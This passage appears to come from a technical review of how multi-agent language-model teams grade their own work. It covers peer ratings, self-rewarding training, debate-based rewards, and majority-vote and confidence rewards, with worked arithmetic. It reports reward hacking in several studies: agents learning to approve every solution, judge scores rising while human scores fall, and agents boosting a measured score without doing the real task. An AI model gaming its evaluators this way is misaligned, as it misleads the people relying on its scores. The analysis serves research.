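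Lost context also causes failures, though its share is hard to measure. Lost conversation history and unexpected restarts together made up only about 5% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues counted. Kim and colleagues measured a broader error, in which an agent leaves out a fact the team had already established, and found rates of 24.1% in teams whose members didn't communicate and 8.3% in teams with a coordinator. A single failed run may also have more than one cause. An agent that drops a requirement from a long conversation, for example, might have kept it with a stronger model or a shorter task. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) therefore allows several labels for each failure.

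Zhou and colleagues could still answer that the missing reward is an indirect cause. Better ways of dividing the work existed, and a system with a reward might have found them before researchers published them. This is plausible, and Mieczkowski and colleagues themselves suggest reinforcement learning on coordination as a next step. Testing it would require starting from one team, having people redesign one copy and using a reward to improve another, with the same budget for both. The existing comparisons don't do this. Chen and colleagues compared their trained coding teams with untrained ones, and ReSo differs from MetaGPT in how it splits tasks and picks agents as well as in its reward.

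Verification failures are the most closely connected to rewards, because a team that can't tell whether its program works can't produce a trustworthy training score either. But a check can be useful without any training. MetaGPT gained its 4.2 and 5.4 points because the engineer used test results to repair the program it was writing. Some of the benefit that people credit to a reward may therefore come from the verifier that the reward requires.

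### The case for a fixed design

A team that doesn't learn from a score can't learn to exploit one. If MetaGPT's tests are too easy, a bad program may pass, but the engineer agent won't get better at writing easy tests from one project to the next. But the models inside the team may have learned bad behavior in their own training, and designers who keep adjusting a team to the same benchmark may fit it to that benchmark's flaws.

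Written rules are also easier to inspect than trained weights. Anyone can read MetaGPT's role prompts and see which documents the architect is supposed to receive. People can watch the messages and stop a run, although Hong and colleagues admit that users have difficulty interrupting an individual agent or restarting from a chosen point.

Much of what makes a team easy to follow doesn't depend on whether it learns. LATTE's chart shows that the lead agent ordered an extra check in 19% of the runs, mostly on difficult tasks. If a team coordinates through ordinary messages, a researcher would have to search the logs for those decisions. A trained team could keep the same kind of chart to show what it decided, but the reasons would be harder to trace than in a team that follows written rules.

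### What companies disclose

For commercial products, outsiders often can't tell whether people designed the coordination or training produced it. OpenAI describes its Codex app as a command centre for software agents working in parallel. Anthropic's Claude Code includes sub-agents and lets users define more, and Anthropic has described how sixteen copies of Claude built a C compiler together. Zhang reviewed the public material on both products up to 4 May 2026 and found descriptions of how the agents run, but nothing on whether coordination was a target of reinforcement learning. Moonshot, by contrast, had published its training method for Kimi's coordinating agent.

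Cemri and colleagues note that Manus, a commercial agent system, may not show users everything its agents do. If such a product splits a task badly, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the cause is an instruction that someone could rewrite or a behavior that a reward encouraged.

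## What happens when agents grade their own or each other's work?

A language model can criticise almost any writing, including its own, so a team with no test suite or answer key can still produce a score, such as the checker's mark out of ten in the median team. Developers have used such judgements to revise a single piece of work, to choose which agents stay on a team and to train the models themselves. Mistakes in training scores can do more damage than a mistaken critique of one program, because they can affect every program the model writes afterwards.

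### Drafting, criticising and revising

The simplest design uses one model and doesn't change its weights. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses three prompts to have a model write a draft, criticize it in specific terms, and revise it to address the criticism. The model repeats the criticism and revision up to four times, with all the earlier drafts and comments in its prompt. It receives no outside feedback.

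The benefit of revision depended heavily on the task. It raised GPT-4's score from 15% to 45% when the model had to fit up to 30 given concepts into one sentence, but only from 92.9% to 93.1% on school mathematics problems. ChatGPT solved 74.8% of the mathematics problems on its first attempt but commented that everything looked good on 94% of its solutions, so it approved most of its wrong answers. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain in mathematics grew to more than 5 percentage points.

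In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a model attempts the same task repeatedly. After a failure, it writes a short note about what went wrong, and its next prompt includes up to three of these notes. Most of the feedback comes from outside the model. For questions about Wikipedia articles, a program compares each answer with the correct one. In a simulated household, the environment reports the result of every action, and a hand-written rule stops an attempt that keeps repeating itself or takes more than 30 actions. With that rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks. For programming, the feedback is partly the model's own, because the model writes the tests that an interpreter runs.

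The difference in feedback between Self-Refine and Reflexion matters when people cite them together as evidence that models can correct themselves. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied reasoning tasks without outside feedback. The models of that time struggled to correct their answers, and their performance sometimes fell after they tried.

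Results with later models are more favourable. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in models' step-by-step reasoning and let them continue. A range of openly available models recovered from the errors within the same response, including some without special training in long reasoning. The two findings can both be true. A model may notice a planted error because it differs from what the model would have written, whereas the misunderstanding behind an error of its own may still be there when it checks its work.

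### Peer ratings in DyLAN

*A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes DyLAN, a system in which all the candidate agents first work on the task in a trial and rate one another. The agents with the highest ratings then form a smaller team that carries out the task.

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, answer a question over three rounds. From the second round on, each agent reads all the answers from the previous round, scores each from 1 to 5 and writes a new answer. In DyLAN's formulas, each agent also scores its own previous answer. The system divides the scores each agent gives by their total, so 5, 4 and 1 become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

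| Agent giving the ratings | Rating of A | Rating of B | Rating of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, in round 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B, in round 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C, in round 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| A, in round 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B, in round 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C, in round 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

In the last round, A and B give the same answer and C gives a different one. DyLAN splits the credit for the last round equally among the agents that agree, so A and B get 0.5 each and C gets nothing. It then passes this credit back one round at a time:

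Iₜ₋₁(i) = Σⱼ Iₜ(j) × wⱼ(i)

Iₜ(j) is agent j's credit in round t, and wⱼ(i) is the rating j gave to i's answer from the round before. For round 2, A gets 0.5 × 0.5 from its own rating plus 0.5 × 0.3 from B's, or 0.40. C's ratings in round 3 have no effect because C has no credit to pass back. An agent's importance score is the sum of its credit over all rounds.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit in round 3 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
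| Credit in round 2 | 0.400 | 0.450 | 0.150 |
| Credit in round 1 | 0.265 | 0.445 | 0.290 |
| Importance score | 1.165 | 1.395 | 0.440 |

If the designer wants a team of two, DyLAN keeps A and B and drops C. It can also drop agents while the chosen team is working. Partway through a run, a separate model ranks the answers, and only the agents that gave the best two continue.

None of this arithmetic uses the correct answer. If C were right and the other two agents had made the same mistake, every number in the tables would be the same, and DyLAN would drop the only agent with the correct answer.

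In practice the ratings were often informative. On five subjects from a general knowledge benchmark, Liu and colleagues used them to choose four of seven agents, and accuracy rose from 63.5% to 73.6%. Four agents chosen at random scored 64.8%, and four that GPT-4 chose from their role descriptions scored 66.7%. The largest gain was in college mathematics, from 40% to 65%. But the researchers sampled only a fifth of the benchmark's questions, which left about 20 in this subject, so the gain amounts to about five questions.

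Liu and colleagues also compared the importance scores with Shapley values, which measure how much accuracy changes, on average, when an agent joins different groups of teammates. Computing Shapley values requires the correct answers. When at least one agent's role matched the subject, the importance scores were closer to the Shapley values than equal scores were (a distance, measured by KL divergence, of 0.00023 versus 0.00036). When no agent's role matched, they were slightly further away than equal scores (0.00035 versus 0.00033). The test covered only three groups of three agents, but the pattern makes sense because agents that don't know a subject can't tell which teammate does.

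### A model that trains on its own preferences

DyLAN's ratings change the membership of a team. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used a model's judgements to change its weights. They started with Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights, and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers to instructions. They also trained it on 1,630 examples of judging, which they kept only if the scores agreed with human rankings. The resulting model then went through this cycle:

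1. It writes four answers to each of several thousand new prompts.
2. It gives each answer up to five points, one each for qualities such as relevance and completeness. It does this three times and averages the results.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt form a pair, and the researchers discard ties.
4. A method called direct preference optimisation adjusts the weights so that the better answer in each pair becomes more probable relative to the worse one.

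The new model then writes and judges the answers for the next cycle. After one cycle, GPT-4 rated the new model's answers better than the old model's in 55.5% of comparisons and worse in 11.7%, with the rest tied. A second cycle gave a similar improvement, with 47.7% wins and 12.5% losses.

GPT-4 wasn't part of the training loop, so these results don't depend only on the model's ratings of its own work. But the improvement did not extend to mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the training mainly helped the model make better use of its existing knowledge. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) likewise describes earlier self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps of a solution instead.

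### Rewards from discussion

With several agents, the judgement can come from an argument between them. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, trained four agents that all began as copies of a small model with 3 billion weights. For each question, one agent proposes a solution, another looks for flaws in it, and a third reads both and gives a score s of 1, 2 or 3. A score of 3 means the solution is correct and the criticism is wrong or unhelpful. A score of 1 means the criticism found a fatal mistake. The rewards are

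solver's reward = (s − 1) / 2

critic's reward = (3 − s) / 2

so whatever one gains, the other loses. The system picks an agent at random for each job, and every agent does all three. For scoring, an agent receives 0 if its output has the right format and −1 if it doesn't, so the reward for this job doesn't depend on the accuracy of the score.

The table gives results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MAPoRL, another method for training several agents, used an answer checker in this comparison.

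| How the agents worked during the test | Untrained | MAPoRL | CoMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one answer | 84.0% | 84.8% | 85.4% |
| One agent, most common of several answers | 85.4% | 85.8% | 87.2% |
| Conversation in the style of AutoGen | 52.6% | 50.0% | 72.4% |
| Debate | 84.6% | 85.4% | 85.2% |

The largest gain in the paper was 19.8 percentage points, in the AutoGen conversation, but the untrained team was far worse than a single agent. After training, the team scored 72.4%, still below the 84.0% of one untrained agent. The other gains are small but mostly consistent across subjects. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, MAPoRL did better than CoMAS in three of the four arrangements.

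Xue and colleagues tested two variants that show how much the results depend on the rules of the discussion. In the first, they removed the separate scorer and rewarded solutions for winning the critics' support and critics for agreeing with one another. The agents learned to approve every solution, and the average reward rose towards its maximum of 1.0. In the second, the agents scored solutions without hearing any criticism. They became stricter, and the reward fell. Both variants were less accurate than the untrained model.

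In the full version, the average reward stayed near 0.5, which Xue and colleagues interpret as a sign of stable training. But the solver's and critic's rewards always add up to 1, so their average is 0.5 whether the solutions are good or bad. The steady average rules out the collapse into universal approval, but only the benchmarks can show whether the agents improved.

*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also has the agents write the questions. The same model, under different prompts, acts as a proposer that writes questions, a solver that answers them and a judge that scores both. Half of the solver's reward is the judge's score for its answer, and the other half is for correct formatting. The proposer's reward is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1: the judge's score for the quality of the question, a difficulty score equal to 1 minus the solver's average score,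 and a formatting score. The judge is rewarded only for its formatting, so it could give every answer the highest score and still earn full reward.

The difficulty score can reward bad questions. Suppose a question is impossible to answer, so the judge gives it a quality score of 0.1 and the solver scores 0. If the formatting is correct, the proposer earns (0.1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.70. A good question with a quality score of 0.9, on which the solver also scores 0.9, earns only (0.9 + 0.1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. The system therefore excludes questions with a quality score below 0.7 from the solver's training pool. Without this filter, average accuracy on benchmarks unlike the starting questions fell from 44.0% to 33.1%.

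Training with the filter on 967 starting questions without answers raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average over 22 benchmarks from 55.3% to 59.9%. Conventional training on the same questions with their correct answers lowered the average from 55.3% to 53.9%. The researchers attribute this drop to the small and varied set of questions.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from the judge's scores for answers. When the researchers stopped training the solver, the average still rose to 57.8%, a gain more than half as large as with full training. The three roles share weights, so training the model to write questions and format its output also changes how it answers.

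### Why the target moves

In CoMAS and Multi-Agent Evolve, the same weights produce both the answers and the scores. Suppose training wrongly teaches the median team's shared model that the median of an even-length list is the lower of the two middle numbers. The coder will write programs that follow this rule, and the checker will give them high marks because it has learned the same rule. The team has no internal signal that distinguishes this error from a real improvement.

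Yuan and colleagues argue against using a frozen judge because it can't improve and may eventually hold back a model that has outgrown it. They compared their model's judgements with human rankings that it hadn't trained on, and found that its judging improved during training along with its answers. They expect this improvement to level off. They needed the human rankings to tell whether the judging had become better or worse.

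Freezing the judge also doesn't correct mistakes it already makes. One of these is self-preference, which *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines as a model favouring its own outputs over text from people or other models. The definition doesn't require the model to recognise its own work. The model might give high marks to the style and reasoning it tends to produce. A judge from the same family as one of the agents, like the one in ReSo, raises a similar concern.

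A model's preference for its own work is reasonable if that work is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) distinguishes justified from harmful self-preference by using tasks where the better answer is known. Much of the self-preference in capable models was justified, and models that were better at a task were also better at judging it. Harmful self-preference persisted on questions that the judge itself got wrong. Stronger models made fewer such mistakes but showed more bias when they did. This is a problem for training because the judge is least reliable on the questions where the model most needs correcting. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the harmful bias.

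Scores can rise without the work improving, even if no weights change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), a model revised essays in response to scores and comments from a second copy of itself, which acted as the judge. Human annotators scored the same essays by the same criteria. Over repeated revisions, the judge's scores rose while the human scores stayed flat or fell. The writer had all the earlier comments in its prompt, so it could adapt to what the judge scored highly.

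Zhou and colleagues' criticism that self-evaluated rewards leave the target "poorly defined" is strongest when the judge trains alongside the agents. With a frozen judge, the target is precisely the outputs that the judge rates most highly, but those may not be the best outputs. DyLAN is closer to the frozen-judge case because its models and scoring formula don't change, although an agent's score depends on which teammates rate it.

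### Is checking easier than producing?

Supporters of self-evaluation can reply that a judge doesn't have to be as capable as the agent it judges. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but checking that 83 × 97 is a solution takes one multiplication. If checking an agent's work is also much easier than doing it, a model could give itself reliable feedback on problems it usually fails to solve.

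Self-Refine's results support this reply for some tasks. GPT-4 tripled its score on a task that required including 30 concepts in a sentence, which a model can check by looking for the concepts one at a time. But to check a mathematical argument, a model often has to work out each step again, and it may repeat the original mistake. The finding that better problem-solvers are better judges also suggests that, on many tasks, checking draws on the same knowledge as producing.

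The case for letting agents grade their own or each other's work is stronger when a check breaks down into steps that the model can do reliably, or when the judge has information that the writer lacked, such as the result of running a program. It is weaker when the judge must decide whether an argument or a plan is sound as a whole. Training also requires a more accurate judge than revision does. A judge that is right 95% of the time may be good enough to improve a draft, but training can teach agents to produce the bad work that the judge mistakenly scores highly.

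Using several agents may help if they make different mistakes. When Xue and colleagues trained two agents based on models from different developers, both did better than agents in a pair that started from the same model. A second copy of a model is likely to make many of the same mistakes as the first.

### Judges that run code or check proofs

A judge can also base its verdict on evidence that it doesn't control. Reflexion's programming agent does this by running tests. On the 50 hardest problems from one benchmark, translated into Rust, GPT-4 alone solved 60%, while the agent solved 68% using tests and written reflections. When Shinn and colleagues removed the tests but kept the reflections, the agent solved only 52%, because it couldn't tell when a program was already correct and kept making harmful changes.

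In Reflexion, the model wrote the tests itself. On HumanEval, a benchmark of Python problems, only 1.4% of the programs that passed its tests were wrong, and Reflexion raised accuracy from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, another Python benchmark, 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, and accuracy fell from 80% to 77%. The interpreter ran the tests correctly in both cases, and the difference lay in how well the tests represented the problem.

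Formal proof has a similar weak point, because agents that write their own specification are still partly grading themselves. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so it will reject a bad argument. But someone still has to specify what the proof should establish. If agents are supposed to write a sorting program and choose to prove only that its output is in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

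Even when someone else chooses the measurement, an agent can score well on it without doing the job. In an early version of *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents repeatedly rewrite programs to improve a score obtained by running them. The score improved but performance on the real task did not in 73.8% of attempts to speed up code for graphics processors and 46.8% of attempts at a set of algorithm problems.

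One compromise is to let an outside check decide whether the team succeeded and use the agents' ratings only to divide the credit. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests this on pairs of agents in which a thinker reasons about a mathematics problem and a solver gives the answer. An answer checker gives the team +1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one. Each agent also rates itself and its partner, and the system turns the ratings into shares of the responsibility. If the thinker's share is 0.7 in one run and averages 0.5 over the group of attempts, its reward for a correct answer is 1 + 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 1.04, and for a wrong answer it is −1.04. The adjustment can never exceed 0.2, so the agents' ratings cannot make the reward for a wrong answer positive.

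The effects on accuracy were mixed. With the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, adding the ratings left the main test score at 87.0%, the same as with a shared reward. It raised the score on one set of competition problems from 82.5% to 85.0% and lowered the score on a set of university-level problems from 27.9% to 26.5%. With a smaller Qwen model, the main score rose from 57.8% to 59.2%, but the competition score fell from 42.5% to 35.0%. Limiting the influence of the agents' ratings protects the team from rewarding its own failures but doesn't make the ratings accurate.

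## Can agreement or confidence stand in for a correct answer?

A system can also score its answers without an answer key or a model to judge them. It can have a model attempt the same question several times and reward the most common answer, or it can reward the answers that the model gives with the most confidence. Some models trained this way have improved about as much as models trained with the correct answers, while others have only become more certain of their mistakes. Most of the experiments used a single model on mathematics problems, so they are only indirect evidence about teams of agents.

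### Rewarding the most common answer

*TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the very questions it has to answer, without showing it the answers. The model attempts each question N times, and every attempt receives

r = 1 if its final answer is the most common of the N answers, and r = 0 otherwise

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to find the median of 1, 3, 6 and 8. Three give the correct answer, 4.5, and five give 3, the lower of the two middle numbers. If the reward is for matching the most common answer, GRPO assigns the five wrong attempts an advantage of +0.77 and the three correct ones −1.29, so training makes the correct answer less probable.

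The correct answer can win the vote even if most attempts are wrong. If 30% of attempts are correct and the rest are spread evenly over seven wrong answers, each wrong answer gets only 10% of the vote. *CoRE* (2026) uses this scattering of errors to explain why voting works as well as it does. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, training on majority votes raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points.

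A wrong vote doesn't make every reward wrong. Suppose three of eight attempts share one wrong answer, four give various other wrong answers and one is correct. The vote picks the shared wrong answer, but the four attempts with other wrong answers correctly receive a reward of 0, so half of the rewards are right.

More attempts make the vote more stable but not necessarily more accurate. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates bad luck in sampling from a model's preference for a wrong answer. If a model is right 40% of the time on a question with two possible answers, a majority of five attempts is wrong 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 is wrong 85% of the time. Extra attempts reduce the effect of luck, so the vote matches the model's preference more reliably even when that preference is wrong.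 Without outside information, a confident wrong majority generally looks the same as a confident right one.

Voting also requires answers that software can compare. Numbers are easy to compare, but two equally good plans for the median program could use entirely different words, and a simple count would treat them as a disagreement.

### Rewarding confidence

Several rewards measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities. In the table, an answer has n tokens, pₜ is the probability of the token the model wrote at position t, and Pₜ is the full set of probabilities at that position. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and U gives every token the same probability.

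| Reward | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Average of KL(U ‖ Pₜ) over the answer | Probabilities that are far from equal |
| Token-level entropy | −1 × average of H(Pₜ) | Little uncertainty about each next token |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average of log pₜ | High probabilities for the tokens written |
| Sequence probability | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | A high probability for the answer as a whole |

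Confidence carries some information about correctness. *Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each position and found that the gap between them tended to be larger and steadier in correct responses than in incorrect ones.

The formulas also reward features unrelated to correctness. Suppose a model writes three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The sequence probability is 0.36 and the average log probability is −0.34. If the model adds a pointless fourth token with probability 0.9, the sequence probability falls to 0.32 but the average log probability rises to −0.28. Rewarding sequence probability therefore favours short answers, while rewarding average log probability favours padding an answer with predictable text.

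### How training sharpens a model's preferences

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed what happens when a model trains on its own votes. They began with a common objective that rewards the model but penalises it for moving away from a reference policy:

J = E[r] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model's policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward stays fixed, the policy that maximises J has a known form. It multiplies the old probability of each response by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A response with the majority answer has r = 1, so its probability is multiplied by e^(1/β) before rescaling. Every other response has r = 0 and is multiplied by 1. If p is the total probability of the majority answer before the update and p′ is its probability afterwards,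 then

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

Each full update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), or about 2.72 when β = 1. With that value, a wrong answer that the model initially gives in 60% of attempts rises to 80%, 92% and 97% over three full updates. If the other 40% of attempts initially gave the correct answer, its share falls to 20%, 8% and 3%.

He et al. proved that the probability of the majority answer approaches 1 if the same answer wins the vote at every step and each update moves the model at least some fixed fraction of the way towards the best policy for the current reward. The final model gives only the answer that won the first vote, though it may reach that answer in different ways. This is called sharpening because training concentrates the model's probabilities on answers it already favoured.

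The reward allows this because a model that always gives the same answer to a question wins every vote and earns the maximum score of 1, whether or not the answer is right. The target is clear, but it can fail the third of the four tests for a well-defined target because its maximum may not match what the designer wants.

The theorem covers only majority voting. For entropy and sequence probability, He and colleagues sketch a proof that relies on more probable answers earning higher rewards. Self-certainty doesn't always have this property, and they say it needs a separate analysis.

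The first assumption holds best when the model makes many attempts. He et al. checked it on four problems with 1,024 attempts per step. The winning answer never changed, and its probability rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps. With fewer attempts, luck matters more. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park et al., 2026) simulated training with eight attempts per step on a question whose two leading answers were closely matched. The answer that started second won 30% of the time. The paper also trained real models on multiple-choice questions and counted an answer as the winner once its probability reached 95%. In the question sets trained for 300 steps, 1,792 questions had a winner, and none of those winners later lost its lead. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is named for the danger that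 a correct answer will disappear when another answer wins.

### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues tested their account on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model from Alibaba. They trained it on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched either the majority vote over eight attempts or the correct answer. At first, training on votes did at least as well as training on correct answers on three sets of competition problems. As training continued, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

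The researchers varied four settings to try to prevent this, but the model eventually got worse under nearly every combination. Even with the most stable settings, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy, with β = 0.005, delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. More attempts per problem made the model collapse sooner. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 attempts and within 220 with 16, but remained stable for a full pass with eight. He and colleagues suggest that a larger group of attempts pushes the model more strongly towards the majority answer.

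The default runs had no penalty, so the theorem describes an idealised version of the experiments. It also predicts only that the model will become certain, not when accuracy on other problems will start to fall.

Different rewards failed in three different ways:

- With majority voting and self-certainty, accuracy declined gradually.
- With sequence probability, answers became too short.
- With the two entropy rewards, the model repeated predictable text.

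He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. They tracked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. That answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more certain of its initial preference.

Whether models collapsed also depended on the size of the training set. Over 600 updates, models trained on 512 or more problems collapsed, but those trained on 32 or 128 didn't. In one test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which almost all the initial votes were wrong. The model settled on wrong answers to those problems but still improved on the competition problems. They suggest that a small training set changes the model's behaviour locally, without disturbing its reasoning in general.

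### Why wrong votes can cancel out

He and colleagues found a case where a model trained with majority votes did much better than its own initial vote. Before training, a majority vote over 1,024 attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 50.8% of the 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition right. After training on those problems with majority votes, the model's individual answers were right 68.1% of the time. Training on some questions must have helped the model with others, because only sharpening its answer to each question could not have raised its accuracy above that of the initial vote.

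Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at a whole batch of questions. Each question contributes a gradient, a direction in which to change the weights, and training applies the sum of these gradients to weights that all the questions share. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore does little harm unless the errors on many questions push the weights in the same direction.

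They compare the update from majority votes with the update that correct answers would have produced:

G_vote = (1 − s) × G_true + E

The shrinkage s is the fraction of the useful update that is missing. The misdirection E is the part of the update at right angles to the useful direction. For example, flipping a fifth of the correct rewards at random gives an average shrinkage of 0.4. The expected update is 60% as long but still points in the useful direction, much as if training used a smaller step.

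How far wrong votes misdirect an update depends on whether their errors are related. Suppose 100 questions in a batch have wrong votes, and each adds an error of length 1 to the update. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum has a length of about √100, or 10. If they all point the same way, the sum has a length of 100. In a batch four times as large, the two sums have lengths of about 20 and 400. The useful part of the update also grows about fourfold, because the gradients from correct answers share a direction. A larger batch therefore reduces the relative effect of unrelated errors, but not of shared errors.

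Wilson and colleagues measured this with cosines, where 1 means two gradients point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. On questions where Qwen3-4B-Base had a wrong majority, the average cosine between gradients from correct answers was 0.0066. For the errors from voting, the average was 0.0002, no higher than the 0.0007 for a random reward. Even a cosine as small as 0.0066 adds up over a batch of hundreds of questions.

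They then estimated the cosine between the expected update from votes and the expected update from correct answers. On five models from the Qwen and Llama families, the estimates ranged from 0.997 to 1.013, and every confidence interval included 1. Sampling error can push an estimate above 1. The next table shows estimates for several rewards on the same answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Reward | Share of rewards that were wrong | Cosine with the update from correct answers |
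|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards with random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct rewards with errors chosen by answer length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| The same, with more errors | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Self-certainty | Not applicable | 0.90 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for answer length | Not applicable | 0.97 |
| Answer length alone | Not applicable | −0.42 |

The researchers introduced errors based on length by flipping the rewards of the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones. This favoured short answers on every question, so the errors reinforced one another. Self-certainty has a similar weakness because it favours confident answers on every question. Its cosine was only 0.76 and 0.79 on two Llama models trained to follow instructions, even after the adjustment for length.

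These comparisons leave out questions on which every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong, because rewards based on the correct answer give no GRPO update on them. Majority voting can still produce an update, even if the model has never found the right answer. When Wilson and colleagues included these questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, the expected direction hardly changed (cosine 0.985), but the misdirection in the batch rose from 43% to 75% of the length of the useful update.

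### Matching updates, different results

The trained models differed in quality despite the close match at each update. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with votes and once with correct answers, using the same problems in the same order. After 20 steps, they compared the two models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| | Before training | Trained on votes | Trained on correct answers |
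|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the most common of 64 answers | 74.7% | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| Gain in the accuracy of single answers, in percentage points | – | 23.7 | 26.2 |

Training on votes produced most of the gain in the accuracy of single answers but only about a quarter of the gain in the accuracy of the most common answer. It mainly taught the model to give its preferred answer more often, as sharpening predicts. It also corrected some preferences. Of 66 especially hard problems on which the majority was initially wrong, 13 had a correct majority after training, while only three of 68 initially correct majorities became wrong.

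Doubling the number of questions in each batch didn't close the gap between voting and correct answers, so random errors within each batch probably didn't cause it. Errors might instead build up from one step to the next. Over nine steps, the errors from voting had an average cosine of 0.030 with one another, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the gradients from correct answers. The sum of the voting errors grew slightly faster than it would have if they were unrelated.

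At step 20, Wilson and colleagues also tried taking the votes from a frozen copy of the initial model, which keeps the training target stable. The frozen model's majority was right on 33% of the questions, compared with 35% for the current model's. But the frozen model's votes produced only 63% of the useful update, while the current model's votes produced 98%.

### How far the two accounts fit together

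The length of training explains part of the difference between the two papers. Wilson and colleagues trained for only 26 steps and never reused a problem. Early results were also good in the paper by He and colleagues, and the collapse came later. Small shared errors might accumulate until they overwhelm the useful part of the update, but neither paper measured the direction of the errors up to a collapse.

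Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail if a model keeps returning to the same questions until its errors accumulate. But tests on small training sets suggest that repetition can't be the whole cause. With 32 problems and 600 updates, the model saw each problem hundreds of times, yet its performance on other problems didn't collapse.

The theorem treats each question separately, while the cancellation result describes the average effect of a batch. Both can hold, because a batch can improve the model in general while the model still settles on wrong answers to some questions. Hwang and colleagues link the two levels by including the effect of shared weights, and they still find that the model settles on one answer to each question. Before training began, their method predicted which answer would win, even when 64 questions shared the weights.

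Results also depend heavily on the model. In the runs by He and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. With a 1.5B Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned, more than 80% of the rewards were correct throughout. Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B, so larger models weren't safer.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. With majority voting as the reward, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training on mathematical text, improved and kept its gains. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while but collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Repeating one output maximises agreement on every question, and voting can't cancel the errors because every sample contains them. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse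 in every setting.

Rahman and colleagues also replaced some of the correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when 70% of the answers were wrong. Llama models did worse once half the answers were wrong, and so did Qwen models on the graph puzzles.

The researchers trace these differences to whether a model's written reasoning supports its final answer. Llama learned to give the rewarded answers quickly, but in mathematics its reasoning often didn't justify them, which suggests memorisation. Its responses were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety wasn't the problem. To test this explanation, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems with full reasoning. The model then improved when trained on majority votes, but it didn't after fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions.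 The gains were largest when the model had also trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

Both studies used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with very different results. Wilson and colleagues estimated a cosine of 0.997 between the updates from votes and from correct answers, while Rahman and colleagues found that majority-vote training didn't improve the model at all. The two groups used different training problems, but the contrast shows that a good first update is weak evidence of how a long training run will turn out.

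### When the voters are teammates

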